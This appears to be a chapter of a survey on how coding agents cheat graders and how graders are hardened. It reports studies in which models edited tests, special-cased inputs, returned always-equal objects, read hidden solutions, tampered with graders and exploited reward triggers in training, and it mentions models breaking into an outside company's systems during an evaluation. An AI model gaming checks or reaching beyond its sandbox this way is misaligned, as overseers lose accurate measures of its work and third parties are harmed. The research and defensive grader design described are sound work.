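In Multi-step SWE, the separate container is only the starting point, because the grader still has to run the agent's code there. Five further measures limit what that code can do:

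| Measure | Flaw it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the program from source | Trusting a finished program that the agent supplied | The agent's source code still runs during the build and the tests |
| Run the agent's code without privileges | Access to the score file and the expected outputs | Mistakes in the permissions, and false reports that the agent's code makes with the access it has |
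| Hide the expected outputs | Answers shipped with the test | Answers that the model remembers |
| End the agent's processes before scoring | Interference from a program left running | Interference while the tests run |
| Give zero when tests are missing | Logic gaps that let a missing result count as a pass | Tests that run but check too little |

Zeng and colleagues attacked early versions of their graders, and several of the attacks show why one safeguard isn't enough. In a task about a file server, a background process changed the score after grading, and the step passed. The current grader sends the score through a channel that the agent's code can't write to. In a task about the programming language Go, a program passed 62 of 133 cases by reading the expected outputs from the grader's files. Now only the administrator account can read those files, and the agent's code runs under another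 account.

In a Java task, the agent's files included a replacement test runner that reported every test as passed. Rebuilding from source wouldn't have prevented this, because the replacement could be part of the source. The grader now loads its own test runner first.

Even if a grader hides the answers, the agent's program may be able to store them during grading and reuse them. In a task to speed up BoringSSL, a cryptography library, one program saved its outputs and returned them when the same inputs came up again. This made a function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The grader now changes the inputs on every timed call.

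Public tests pose a similar problem, because a model may have learned their answers in training. Some graders therefore add altered versions with new expected outputs. Zeng and colleagues still don't rule out memorisation. For one library, they compared the lines that agents wrote with the original source code. A median of 9% of the lines matched exactly, and the maximum was 21%. Some matches are coincidences, and the comparison would miss a copy with renamed variables.

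Zero for missing tests applies when the build fails, when a group of tests runs fewer cases than it should, or when grading takes too long. This is the fail-closed choice, and it can fail correct work if the grading machine is slow. Such errors add up because an agent must pass every step to solve a task. If the grader wrongly failed 1% of correct steps, an agent that did all eight steps of a typical task correctly would still fail the task in

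1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7%

of its attempts.

Other flaws depend on the task. In 56 tasks, the agent can reach only the service that runs its model, but the 13 tasks about moving old software to newer systems allow access to the public internet. Some tasks may also have weak tests, although software engineers reviewed each task twice. The attacks in the paper came from the benchmark's own developers, so they are weaker evidence than an outside audit would be.

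Multi-step SWE grades with programs alone, so it doesn't need a defence against prompt injection and has none. *sudo L7* (2026), a coding benchmark, does need one because it gives the agent's changes and the test output to a grading model. It marks off the agent's output so that the grading model doesn't treat it as part of its instructions, and the model ignores any instruction files that the agent left behind. The benchmark also takes the grade directly from the model's output instead of from a file that the agent could have changed.

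### Keeping the answers out of the container

Even in Multi-step SWE, the agent's code runs in the container where the grader works out the result, and only file permissions separate that code from the answers. Grading in a separate container doesn't solve this by itself. DeepSWE does so, but its harness applies the agent's patch in that container, so every file in the patch is present when the tests run. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which another team moved the graders of Terminal-Bench tasks into clean containers and repeatedly strengthened them. The strongest attacker, which could read the grader's code, still succeeded in 63% of its attempts.

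Their own system, SplitBench, works like the short grader for `refundable`. One container runs the agent's program on the test inputs, and a trusted program outside it holds the expected answers and compares the outputs with them. Each test, or group of tests that belong together, gets a fresh container, so nothing left over from one can affect the next.

The trusted program still has to check the data it receives. In one task, it reserved memory based on a number reported by the agent's program, so a huge number could have exhausted the machine's memory. A grader should check that each answer is within set limits on size and range before using it.

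Houlamy and colleagues had coding agents convert the tasks of Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE to this design. The agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks, at a median cost of about $10 per task. On ordinary attempts by agents, the new, stricter graders agreed with the old ones 98.7% of the time.

The researchers also collected 429 attacks while converting the tasks. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none, but rejecting these attacks was a condition of the conversion. A more informative test used new attackers, who could read all of the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of their completed attempts. Houlamy and colleagues found no attack that succeeded because of a flaw in SplitBench itself. Most of the successful attacks exploited weak tests in the original tasks.

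## What models do when passing the check is rewarded

Several studies, unlike the BenchJack audit, have measured how often models cheat when simply given a task. The rates range from a fraction of one percent of tasks to all of them, depending on the tasks, the instructions and what counts as cheating.

### Cheating in ordinary test runs

CAISI's search of old transcripts, which found the SWE-bench cases mentioned earlier, also covered other benchmarks, with models from 2025 or earlier. A language model searched the transcripts, and people confirmed every successful case.

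| Benchmark | What the agent did | Successful cases |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Passed the tests without a real fix | 5 by o4-mini, none by four other models |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Read a newer version of the code | 2 by o3, none by four other models |
| Cybench, 40 hacking puzzles | Found the answer online | 3 by GPT-5, 1 by o3 |
| CVE-Bench (internal version), 15 tasks | Disrupted the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% of all runs |

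Each model attempted each SWE-bench task once, so o4-mini's five cases are 1.0% of its runs, compared with the average of 0.2% given earlier for all five models. In one case, a line of code stopped the program whenever a certain condition was false, and the task was to fix the fault that made the condition false. o4-mini instead turned the line into a comment, so Python ignored it and the tests passed.

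The higher rate on CVE-Bench probably has more to do with its graders than with the models. An agent is supposed to attack a server through one particular known flaw, but the grader checks only whether the attack had the right effect, such as making the server stop responding. GPT-4o made the server stop responding by sending it endless random data. Five models found unintended solutions, often to the same few tasks. CVE-Bench has only 15 tasks, so a few weak graders have a large effect on the total.

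Hamin and Edelman describe these rates as lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases. Failed attempts were much more common. For example, all five models edited test files in some of their SWE-bench runs, but the harness restored the files before grading. If it hadn't, more of these attempts would probably have succeeded.

### Tests that contradict the task

A reviewer reading a transcript has to decide whether an odd fix is a cheat or an honest mistake. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, mostly avoid this problem by using tests that no correct program can pass. For the `refundable` function described earlier, such a test file could look like this:

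```python
assert refundable(340, 120) == 220
assert refundable(340, 120) == 221    # added
```

This is the "conflicting" version of a task. In the "one-off" version, the wrong value replaces the right one. The researchers had a language model alter the tests of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems. For SWE-bench, they discarded any altered test that the original fix or an empty patch could pass.

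The agent could read and edit the tests, and it had up to ten submissions with feedback on failures. Its instructions were not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests contradicted the task. An ideal agent would therefore pass none of the tasks. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks (3 of 103).

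The agents used four methods. They edited the tests, wrote special cases for the tested inputs, counted the calls to a function so that it could give a different answer the second time, or returned an object that evaluated as equal to whatever the test compared it with. GPT-5 and o3 used all four on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect on how often models cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated in up to 92% of cases under looser instructions and in 1% under the strictest. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest instructions told the agent both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests. Doing both is impossible on these tasks, so "cheating" is a little harsh as a label for passing under those instructions. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench,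 where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

Zhong and colleagues also changed what the agent could do:

- Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.
- Making the tests read-only helped most with models that mainly edit tests. It didn't stop special cases or objects that equal everything.
- Allowing several submissions raised the average success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.
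- Letting the agent end the task by asking for human help cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

The last of these results suggests that the models cheated partly because they had no acceptable way to give up. A shop's agent that can only issue a refund or keep trying is in a similar position, which is a reason to give it a tool that refers the order to a manager.

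### Answers left within reach

An agent in ImpossibleBench can pass only by cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) instead measured how often agents take a shortcut when they could also do the work. For each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, the researchers added a folder named `admin` to the agent's environment, containing the reference solution and the hidden tests. A monitor recorded whether the agent opened those files, so nobody had to interpret a transcript.

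Five agents attempted every task under five sets of instructions, which gave 2,225 transcripts. After excluding runs that crashed or timed out, 2,183 remained. This table gives the number of runs in which the agent opened the files:

| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 87 (34%) | 27 of 88 (31%) | 20 of 88 (23%) | 40 of 89 (45%) | 41 of 86 (48%) |
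| Avoid any hacking vulnerability | 14 of 88 (16%) | 15 of 86 (17%) | 10 of 85 (12%) | 22 of 88 (25%) | 52 of 87 (60%) |
| Don't exploit an information leak | 5 of 87 (6%) | 2 of 88 (2%) | 2 of 86 (2%) | 5 of 88 (6%) | 46 of 88 (52%) |
| Don't access solution or test files | 0 of 89 | 1 of 88 (1%) | 0 of 86 | 3 of 88 (3%) | 6 of 86 (7%) |
| Don't read the contents of `admin/` | 0 of 88 | 0 of 87 | 0 of 88 | 4 of 88 (5%) | 14 of 86 (16%) |

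Roth and colleagues consider the second row the most realistic, because a developer can forbid cheating in general but can't name a weakness they haven't discovered. For four of the five models, the general warning roughly halved the rate, and naming the kind of weakness cut it much further. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in about half its runs until the instructions mentioned solution and test files. In one run, it reasoned about whether running the reference solution was an exploit and concluded that doing so was legitimate problem-solving.

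Even when explicitly told not to read the contents of the folder, GLM-5.2 reasoned in one run that it might still be allowed to run the files.

The first row should be read more leniently than the others. The researchers describe the note they placed in the folder as a sign that agents shouldn't explore there, but the text they reproduce only explains what the files are for. An agent without further instructions might reasonably treat the files as part of the project. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The monitor counts that as a hack, although the model didn't deceive anyone.

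The rates also leave out any cheating that didn't involve the folder, and agents don't always stay within the test environment. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roth and colleagues cite the incident among the reasons for measuring this behaviour.

### Why the rates differ so much

Roth and colleagues also ran four of their five models on two other benchmarks. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, but on at most 2% in EvilGenie, another test of cheating by coding agents. The ranking also changed, with GLM-5.2 cheating most often of the four when the answers were in a folder and least often when the tests were impossible.

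Much of the difference in cheating rates comes from which tasks are counted. On every ImpossibleBench task, the agent must either cheat or fail, while most SWE-bench tasks have an honest solution that a good model will find. A model that cheats whenever it gets stuck could still have a cheating rate near zero on tasks it can solve.

Agents opened the `admin` folder more often on harder tasks, but in ImpossibleBench they cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent needs to understand the code before it can work around a test, which takes longer on a hard task. Copying a solution from a folder takes about the same effort regardless of difficulty.

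How often a model cheats also depends on the kind of shortcut, which a single cheating rate would not show. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, an earlier study from the same group, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models four kinds of shortcut in 21 text games. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited bugs in the games' code in 28% of trials. Grok 4.1 Fast opened hidden solutions in 56% of trials but never tampered with an opponent's instructions.

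That study also counted a series of three games as one trial, and counted the trial as a hack if the agent cheated in any of them. If an agent cheated in 10% of games, independently each time, it would cheat in

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

of trials. In practice, the games aren't independent. In a separate test with ten games of Wordle in a row, an agent that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

Reviewers who read transcripts miss some cheating. When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to pick out transcripts of agents known to have cheated, the models caught 86% to 89% on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. Some of the agents they missed had justified the wrong behaviour as "backward compatibility". If a reviewer catches half of the cheating and finds it in 1% of runs, the real rate is about 2%.

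### One model, three scores

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected a higher cheating rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

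| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

A small example shows why the gap is so large. Suppose ten tasks each take a person 20 hours, and the model solves three honestly, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 43% (three of seven) if they are left out, and 60% if they count as successes. Only the last is above 50%, so the model's horizon exceeds 20 hours only if cheats count as successes. The longest tasks affect a high estimate most, and METR had no data on several of them after excluding the cheating attempts.

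None of the three methods shows whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that it couldn't have, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

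### What training on a check rewards

The models discussed so far had already finished training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a check's verdicts determine what the model learns. The model makes several attempts at each task, and the check gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the task's average, and less likely to produce attempts like those that scored below it.

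Suppose the model's attempts are correct with probability c. Correct work passes with probability t, and wrong work passes with probability a. The expected reward is

c·t + (1 − c)·a = a + (t − a)c

For a model that is right 60% of the time, and a check that passes 95% of correct work and 5% of wrong work, this is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.59. The table compares four checks:

| Chance of being correct (c) | Perfect check | t = 0.95, a = 0.05 | t = 0.7, a = 0.3 | t = 0.5, a = 0.5 |
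|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

With the first three checks, the reward rises as the model improves, and a model that is always right still earns the most. The checks' errors only make the rise less steep. The constant a has no effect on learning, because it adds the same amount to every attempt and the program compares attempts with their average. Learning depends instead on t − a, the average advantage of a correct attempt over a wrong one. With the third check, this is 0.4 instead of 1, so training still favours correct answers, but more weakly. If t − a is zero, the verdict carries no information, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers.

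*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in such checks. Random errors mostly behave as the formula predicts. In one study, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 4.8% on a set of mathematics problems before training and 75.9% after training with correct rewards. When the researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, so that t = 0.6 and a = 0.4, it still reached 72.0%. When they reversed the rewards for 50%, so that t − a was zero, it learned nothing.

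The formula doesn't explain everything. In the same study, a Llama model collapsed when the researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, even though t − a was still 0.4. In another study, false accepts did slightly more damage than false rejects when t − a was the same. Training budgets are also limited in practice, so a model that learns more slowly may end up worse.

### Errors that a model can trigger

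The formula treats t and a as fixed. That is reasonable if the check errs at random, but many checks make the same mistake whenever a result has a particular feature. If the model can produce that feature at will, its behaviour changes the error rate.

Suppose the check accepts anything that contains a certain trigger, such as a word, and the model includes it in a share q of its attempts. If the trigger doesn't affect whether the work is correct, the expected reward becomes

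q + (1 − q)(a + (t − a)c)

The model now has two ways to raise its reward from 0.59, its value with no triggers. Being correct every time would raise it to 0.95, while including the trigger every time would raise it to 1 without improving the work. As q grows, the incentive to be correct also shrinks, because the advantage of a correct attempt is now (1 − q)(t − a). This advantage falls from 0.9 at q = 0 to 0.09 at q = 0.9. At q = 1, every attempt gets the same reward, so the training program has no differences in reward to use.

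*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these perfectly, so the researchers could add one kind of error at a time to the check and still measure how many answers were right. They trained two small models for 500 steps. Both started at about 20% correct and, in preliminary runs with a perfect check, reached about 90%.

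| Error added to the check | Effect on the share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random false accepts or false rejects | Rises more slowly, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Rises more slowly; the model drops the format |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops improving at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving at a lower level |
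| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

According to Gupta and Joshi, the final rate was 85.6% with the perfect check, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". Both words earned a full reward, so the difference must come from what the models wrote around them. Models put "Certainly" in front of an ordinary, mostly correct worked solution, but with "python" they wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output.

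Egashira and colleagues compared triggers by how well answers containing them scored under a perfect check, relative to the average for the same question. Common triggers led to collapse when they came with worse answers, and usually stopped progress early when they came with better ones. Rare triggers that came with worse answers tended to disappear before the model learned to use them.

Measuring a check's error rate before training gives little warning of problems during training. In one comparison, the first check accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. The second accepted them on only one side, so it made fewer errors at the start, but training with it went worse, probably because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

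False rejects did less lasting damage, even when a check rejected nearly every correct answer. One check rejected every correct answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other model learned to repeat words until the language detector misidentified the language. After that, both could learn arithmetic. But if a check rejects every correct answer to one kind of question, whatever the answer's form, the model has nothing to learn from on those questions.

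Using a perfect check on one step in ten was enough for the models to overcome most of the errors that had stopped their progress, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases, the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. A developer who looked only at the faulty check would see perfect scores whether the arithmetic was right or wrong.

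### An ordinary weak test suite

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, while Zhang studied errors already present in a test suite that developers use for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks, using the original tests (about three per task) to reward one copy and an extended suite (about 105 per task) to reward the other. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps.

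The copy trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the other copy. On new tasks, where the extended tests scored both copies, it scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. The weak tests therefore inflated the training score without much effect on programming ability.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. About 48% were definitely wrong. The rest included correct programs that a faulty extended test had rejected. So the original suite was rewarding bad code, but the share of rewards that went to such programs stayed flat as training went on. In longer runs with two other small models, it didn't grow over 800 steps either, though for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise.

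The untrained models already made the same mistakes, which suggests that training with weak tests left existing errors in place rather than adding new ones. When a right and a wrong program for the same task both passed, they got the same reward, so training didn't favour either. Wrong code had an advantage only when every passing program in a group was wrong, which happened in 12% to 14% of the groups where anything passed.

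Zhang's results probably differ from those of the "python" experiment because no single behaviour worked on every task. A mistake that slips past the tests for one task is useless on the next, so the model had no general habit to learn. A grader that shares a container with the agent is more dangerous because one trick may work on every task. Zhang's results also come from small models and short tasks, and a stronger model might find weaknesses that these models couldn't.

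### When cheating becomes a habit

Some training studies do let the model cheat with a general trick. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which eight models could overwrite the program that tested them. Two learned to do it, and their real performance stopped improving. In a second version, six models first trained on transcripts of another model's work, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed.

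In another study in the survey, the model tried to overwrite the evaluator, failed, stopped trying for a while, and later succeeded. By the end, one small model, Phi-4-mini, cheated in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the tasks. Cheating was most likely when honest rewards were scarce, since a model that rarely solves a task forgoes little reward by trying something else.

Evidence from larger-scale training on coding tasks comes from the Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*. The team classified the behaviour of one of its models in training runs, after removing some obvious leaks from the environment. The model passed 60.0% of the runs overall. These were some of the suspicious behaviours:

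| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the grading program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Looking up the fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving material from the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Runs with tampering passed less often than average, while runs in which the model retrieved part of the solution passed more often. If these behaviours caused the difference, training on the pass rate would discourage tampering and encourage searching for answers. The figures aren't enough to establish this, because an agent may be more likely to tamper when it is already failing.

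The team then filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests and monitored the agent's behaviour during training. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both figures are percentages of all tasks, the total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. A developer who tracked only the pass rate would have thought the better training had made the model worse.

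The Qwen Team, citing Skalse and colleagues, calls reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of sustained training on an imperfect score. This claim is stronger than Skalse and colleagues' theorem, and Zhang's models didn't learn to hack. The evidence on what generally happens is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

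Zhang cites an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), which found that a model that learned to hack its rewards could also act against its developers' intentions in other ways. The wrong programs that passed MBPP's tests read like honest attempts, so Zhang doesn't assume that rewarding them would have the same effect. Zhang also cites Beigi and colleagues (2026), who found that a model's cheating rate could fall to 3% under correct rewards while the model kept the ability to cheat.

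## Testing a check and making it harder to game

A model trained on a faulty check may keep the bad behavior it learned even after someone repairs the check, so it is better to find the faults before training. Developers can test a check like any other program, by giving it inputs whose correct verdict they already know.

### Six calls for the refund gate

A small test set for the refund gate could look like this, with pytest running each case as a separate test:

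```python
import pytest

STATE = {"orders": {
    "A17": {"paid": 340, "refunded": 0},
    "B42": {"paid": 900, "refunded": 310},
}}

CASES = [
    ("A17", 120, "allow"),            # valid
    ("A17", 341, "reject"),           # more than the customer paid
    ("A17", "120", "reject"),         # malformed: text
    ("A17", float("nan"), "reject"),  # malformed: not a number
    ("B42", 190, "allow"),            # exactly 500 in total
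    ("B42", 191, "reject"),           # one dollar over
]

@pytest.mark.parametrize("order_id, amount, expected", CASES)
def test_gate(order_id, amount, expected):
    args = {"order_id": order_id, "amount": amount}
    assert gate("issue_refund", args, STATE) == expected
```

The original ten-line gate fails three of the six tests. It raises an error on the text "120", allows NaN, and allows the refunds totaling 191 dollars because it compares each refund with the limit separately. With the running total and the `valid_amount` function described earlier, it passes all six.

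The test set may be incomplete even if the gate passes all six tests. A developer can look for gaps by planting a small fault in the gate and checking that a test fails. If `valid_amount` used `<` where it should use `<=`, it would wrongly refuse a single refund of exactly 500 dollars, but all six tests would still pass. A seventh test, with a 500-dollar refund on an untouched order, would catch this fault.

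These tests call the function directly, so they can't detect a harness that never calls it, for instance because someone renamed the tool or moved the script. The harness should therefore send one forbidden call along the normal route at the start of each session, and start the agent only if the gate refuses it:

```python
result = harness.call("issue_refund", {"order_id": "TEST1", "amount": 501})
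if result.refused_by != "refund_gate":
    raise SystemExit("The refund gate did not refuse a forbidden call.")
agent.start()
```

TEST1 should be an existing order record, with 900 dollars paid and nothing refunded. If the order didn't exist, the gate would refuse the call for that reason and the limit would go untested. The order should also belong to a test account at the payment service, so that no real money moves if the gate fails. A gate that refuses everything would pass this test too, so the harness should also send a permitted refund on another test order.

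### Altering a run that is known to be right

Tests are harder to write for a grader that judges a long series of actions. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta in which agents handle email, calendars and cab bookings on a simulated phone. For each task, people wrote the shortest series of changes that solves it. The grader tries to match each change to one of the agent's actions. Code compares identifiers, order and timing, and a language model compares free text, such as the body of an email.

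To test this grader, a step they call "verifying the verifier", the researchers alter the known-good series in ways that should or should not change the verdict. They submit both versions and see whether the grader agrees. Under Gaia2's rules, suitable alterations would include these:

| Change to the correct series | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| Reword an email without changing its meaning | pass |
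| Look up a contact one more time | pass |
| Swap two actions that don't depend on each other | pass |
| Reply to a different email | fail |
| Leave out one of the changes | fail |
| Order a cab a minute later than the task says | fail |

One correct run yields many tests this way, and nobody has to label them. Froger and colleagues point out that the method catches only behaviour that someone anticipated, and that an altered run may not resemble anything an agent would do. They therefore also labelled 450 runs by real agents by hand and compared the grader with a language model that judged the same runs alone:

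| | Agrees with the human label | Passed runs that were right | Right runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and model together | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| Model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |

These percentages imply that about 140 of the 450 runs were right. The model alone must then have passed roughly 100 of the 310 wrong runs, while the combined grader passed one or two.

The same idea works on a final database. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) tests the released graders of two benchmarks by making real edits and saving the resulting state as evidence of each failure. In the shop, deleting the address on another order would expose the gap in the short refund grader.

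### An attack that nobody anticipated

Froger and colleagues also trained an agent with their grader's verdicts as the reward. In the search tasks, the only change the agent has to make is to send the user an answer, so the verdict depends mostly on the language model that compares the text. The agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex text that looked like program code. The answers contained no useful information, but the code-like text caused the language model to accept them.

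Adding the same check on message style to every task stopped the problem in later training runs. Altering known-good runs would be unlikely to have revealed this fault, since nobody would think to replace an answer with pages of meaningless code. The 99% in the table doesn't rule out similar faults either, because the labelled runs came from agents that tried to do the tasks, not from agents trained against this grader.

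### Planted faults and generated cases

A developer can cover more ground by having a program generate test cases, which programmers call fuzzing. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated wrong answers to arithmetic problems, wrong tool calls and wrong programs, and gave each one to two graders, one faulty and one strict. The share of wrong answers that each grader accepted, averaged over ten runs, was:

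| Task | Faulty grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.83 | 0 |
| Tool calls | 0.87 | 0 |
| Programs | 0.56 | 0 |

Ray planted the faults and generated cases to trigger them, so the range of 0.56 to 0.87 doesn't estimate how often graders in use are wrong. The zeros hold only for the generated cases, as Ray acknowledges. The main test also contained no correct answers for tool calls and programs, so it couldn't show whether the strict graders would reject correct ones.

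The more useful result concerns which repairs removed the errors. The faulty grader for tool calls only checked that the required fields were present. Ray added one test at a time:

| Test added | Wrong calls accepted, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| Tool name is right | 374 |
| Values are right | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 |
| No field appears twice | 62 |
| Nothing but the call itself | 0 |

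Checking the values helped most, but that partly reflects how Ray designed the experiment. There were eight kinds of wrong call, apparently about 62 of each, so the size of each drop mostly depends on how many kinds a test catches. A shop should weight the kinds by how often its own agent produces them and how much damage each would do.

Ray then ran three existing open-source checkers on similar cases. The mathematics checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right number in the text but not as a marked final answer, so accepting them is an error only if the task requires that marking. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of all 100 answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls because it couldn't read any of them. A false-accept rate of zero therefore means little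 without the share of inputs the check could read.

### Attack and repair

Planted faults and generated cases both depend on what their author thought of, and a model told to cheat may find something else. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, have three models take turns on each task. (Zhong also led the ImpossibleBench study.)

1. The hacker gets up to three attempts to pass the grader without doing the task. It can read the grader's code but not change it.
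2. If an attack works, the fixer edits the grader to reject it.
3. The solver does the task honestly. If its work passes, the edit stays. If not, the program discards the edit and tells the fixer why.

The process repeats for up to ten rounds, or until the hacker fails three times in a row. Access to the code helps a weak hacker find faults that a stronger one might find without it. One KernelBench grader computed speed by dividing the time the reference program took by the time the agent's program took, so anything that slowed the reference program raised the score. Hackers that could read the code exploited this twice, but none of the 49 attempts without the code did.

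The hacker and fixer were both Gemini 3 Flash, a small Google model. To test the repaired graders, the researchers attacked them with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, without hints. These are the results for one KernelBench task, whose grading code is the same as that of the other 99:

| KernelBench grader | Attacks that pass | Honest solutions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 98% |
| After 5 rounds | 0% | 0% |
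| After 5 rounds, over-strict parts removed | 61% | 98% |
| After 13 rounds | 0% | 0% |
| After 13 rounds, over-strict parts removed | 0% | 98% |

The loop's own output blocked every attack, but it also rejected every honest solution. One repair had disabled the standard way to load custom code for a graphics processor, which most honest solutions use. Step 3 never failed because, to save computing time, the researchers had replaced the solver model with a fixed reference solution that doesn't load code this way. The researchers then showed the fixer the rejected solutions and had it relax the grader. After five rounds, relaxing it let most of the attacks back in, so the zero in the second row came from a grader that accepted nothing. The later repairs kept blocking attacks, and attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 also fell from 61% to zero.

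The researchers used a solver model on 77 Terminal Bench tasks. The pass rate fell from 39% to 17% for unhinted attacks and from 50% to 39% for attacks based on published exploits. It also fell for honest attempts, from 76% to 65%. In a task about repairing a statistical program, the fixer added a test that compares the program's intermediate values with a reference. The test stops agents from faking the final result, but it also rejects sound solutions that use a slightly different formula.

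Changing the grader cannot fix every task. One task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the container this leaves the same traces as deleting the file without overwriting it.

### Adding a separate container and stricter approval

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, improved the method in October. (This is not the team behind Multi-step SWE.) Before the loop starts, a program moves the grader into its own container and copies in only the files the agent was supposed to produce. The fixer may edit the list of files as well as the grader. Each edit now needs three approvals:

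- A reviewing model confirms that the edit doesn't weaken a real test or change what the task requires.
- All stored honest solutions still pass.
- A model that hasn't seen the grader or the reference solution solves the task from scratch, and its work passes.

The last step matters because stored solutions cover only what earlier agents did. In one task, an edit passed all 11 stored solutions but omitted from the list a file that a new, equally valid solution needed. The fixer then added the file and kept its new test.

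GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, did the attacking and repairing on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. Claude Opus 5 was the most successful of the three stronger models that then attacked the results:

| Attempts by Claude Opus 5 that pass | Original | Separate container only | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attacks without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
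| Attacks with hints about known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Honest attempts by the other two models also stayed within about two points of their original rates, a clear improvement on the June version. The separate container provided most of the protection against published exploits but almost none against an attacker that could read the grader. Houlamy and colleagues cite the 63% figure. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 49.3% and 40.2% of such attempts. With three attempts per task, Claude Opus 5 still beat 71.6% of the graders.

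An agent under test usually can't see the grader, so the second row may be closer to normal use. But many benchmarks publish their grading code, and a model may have been trained on it or may find it online. For a public benchmark, the last row is at least as relevant.

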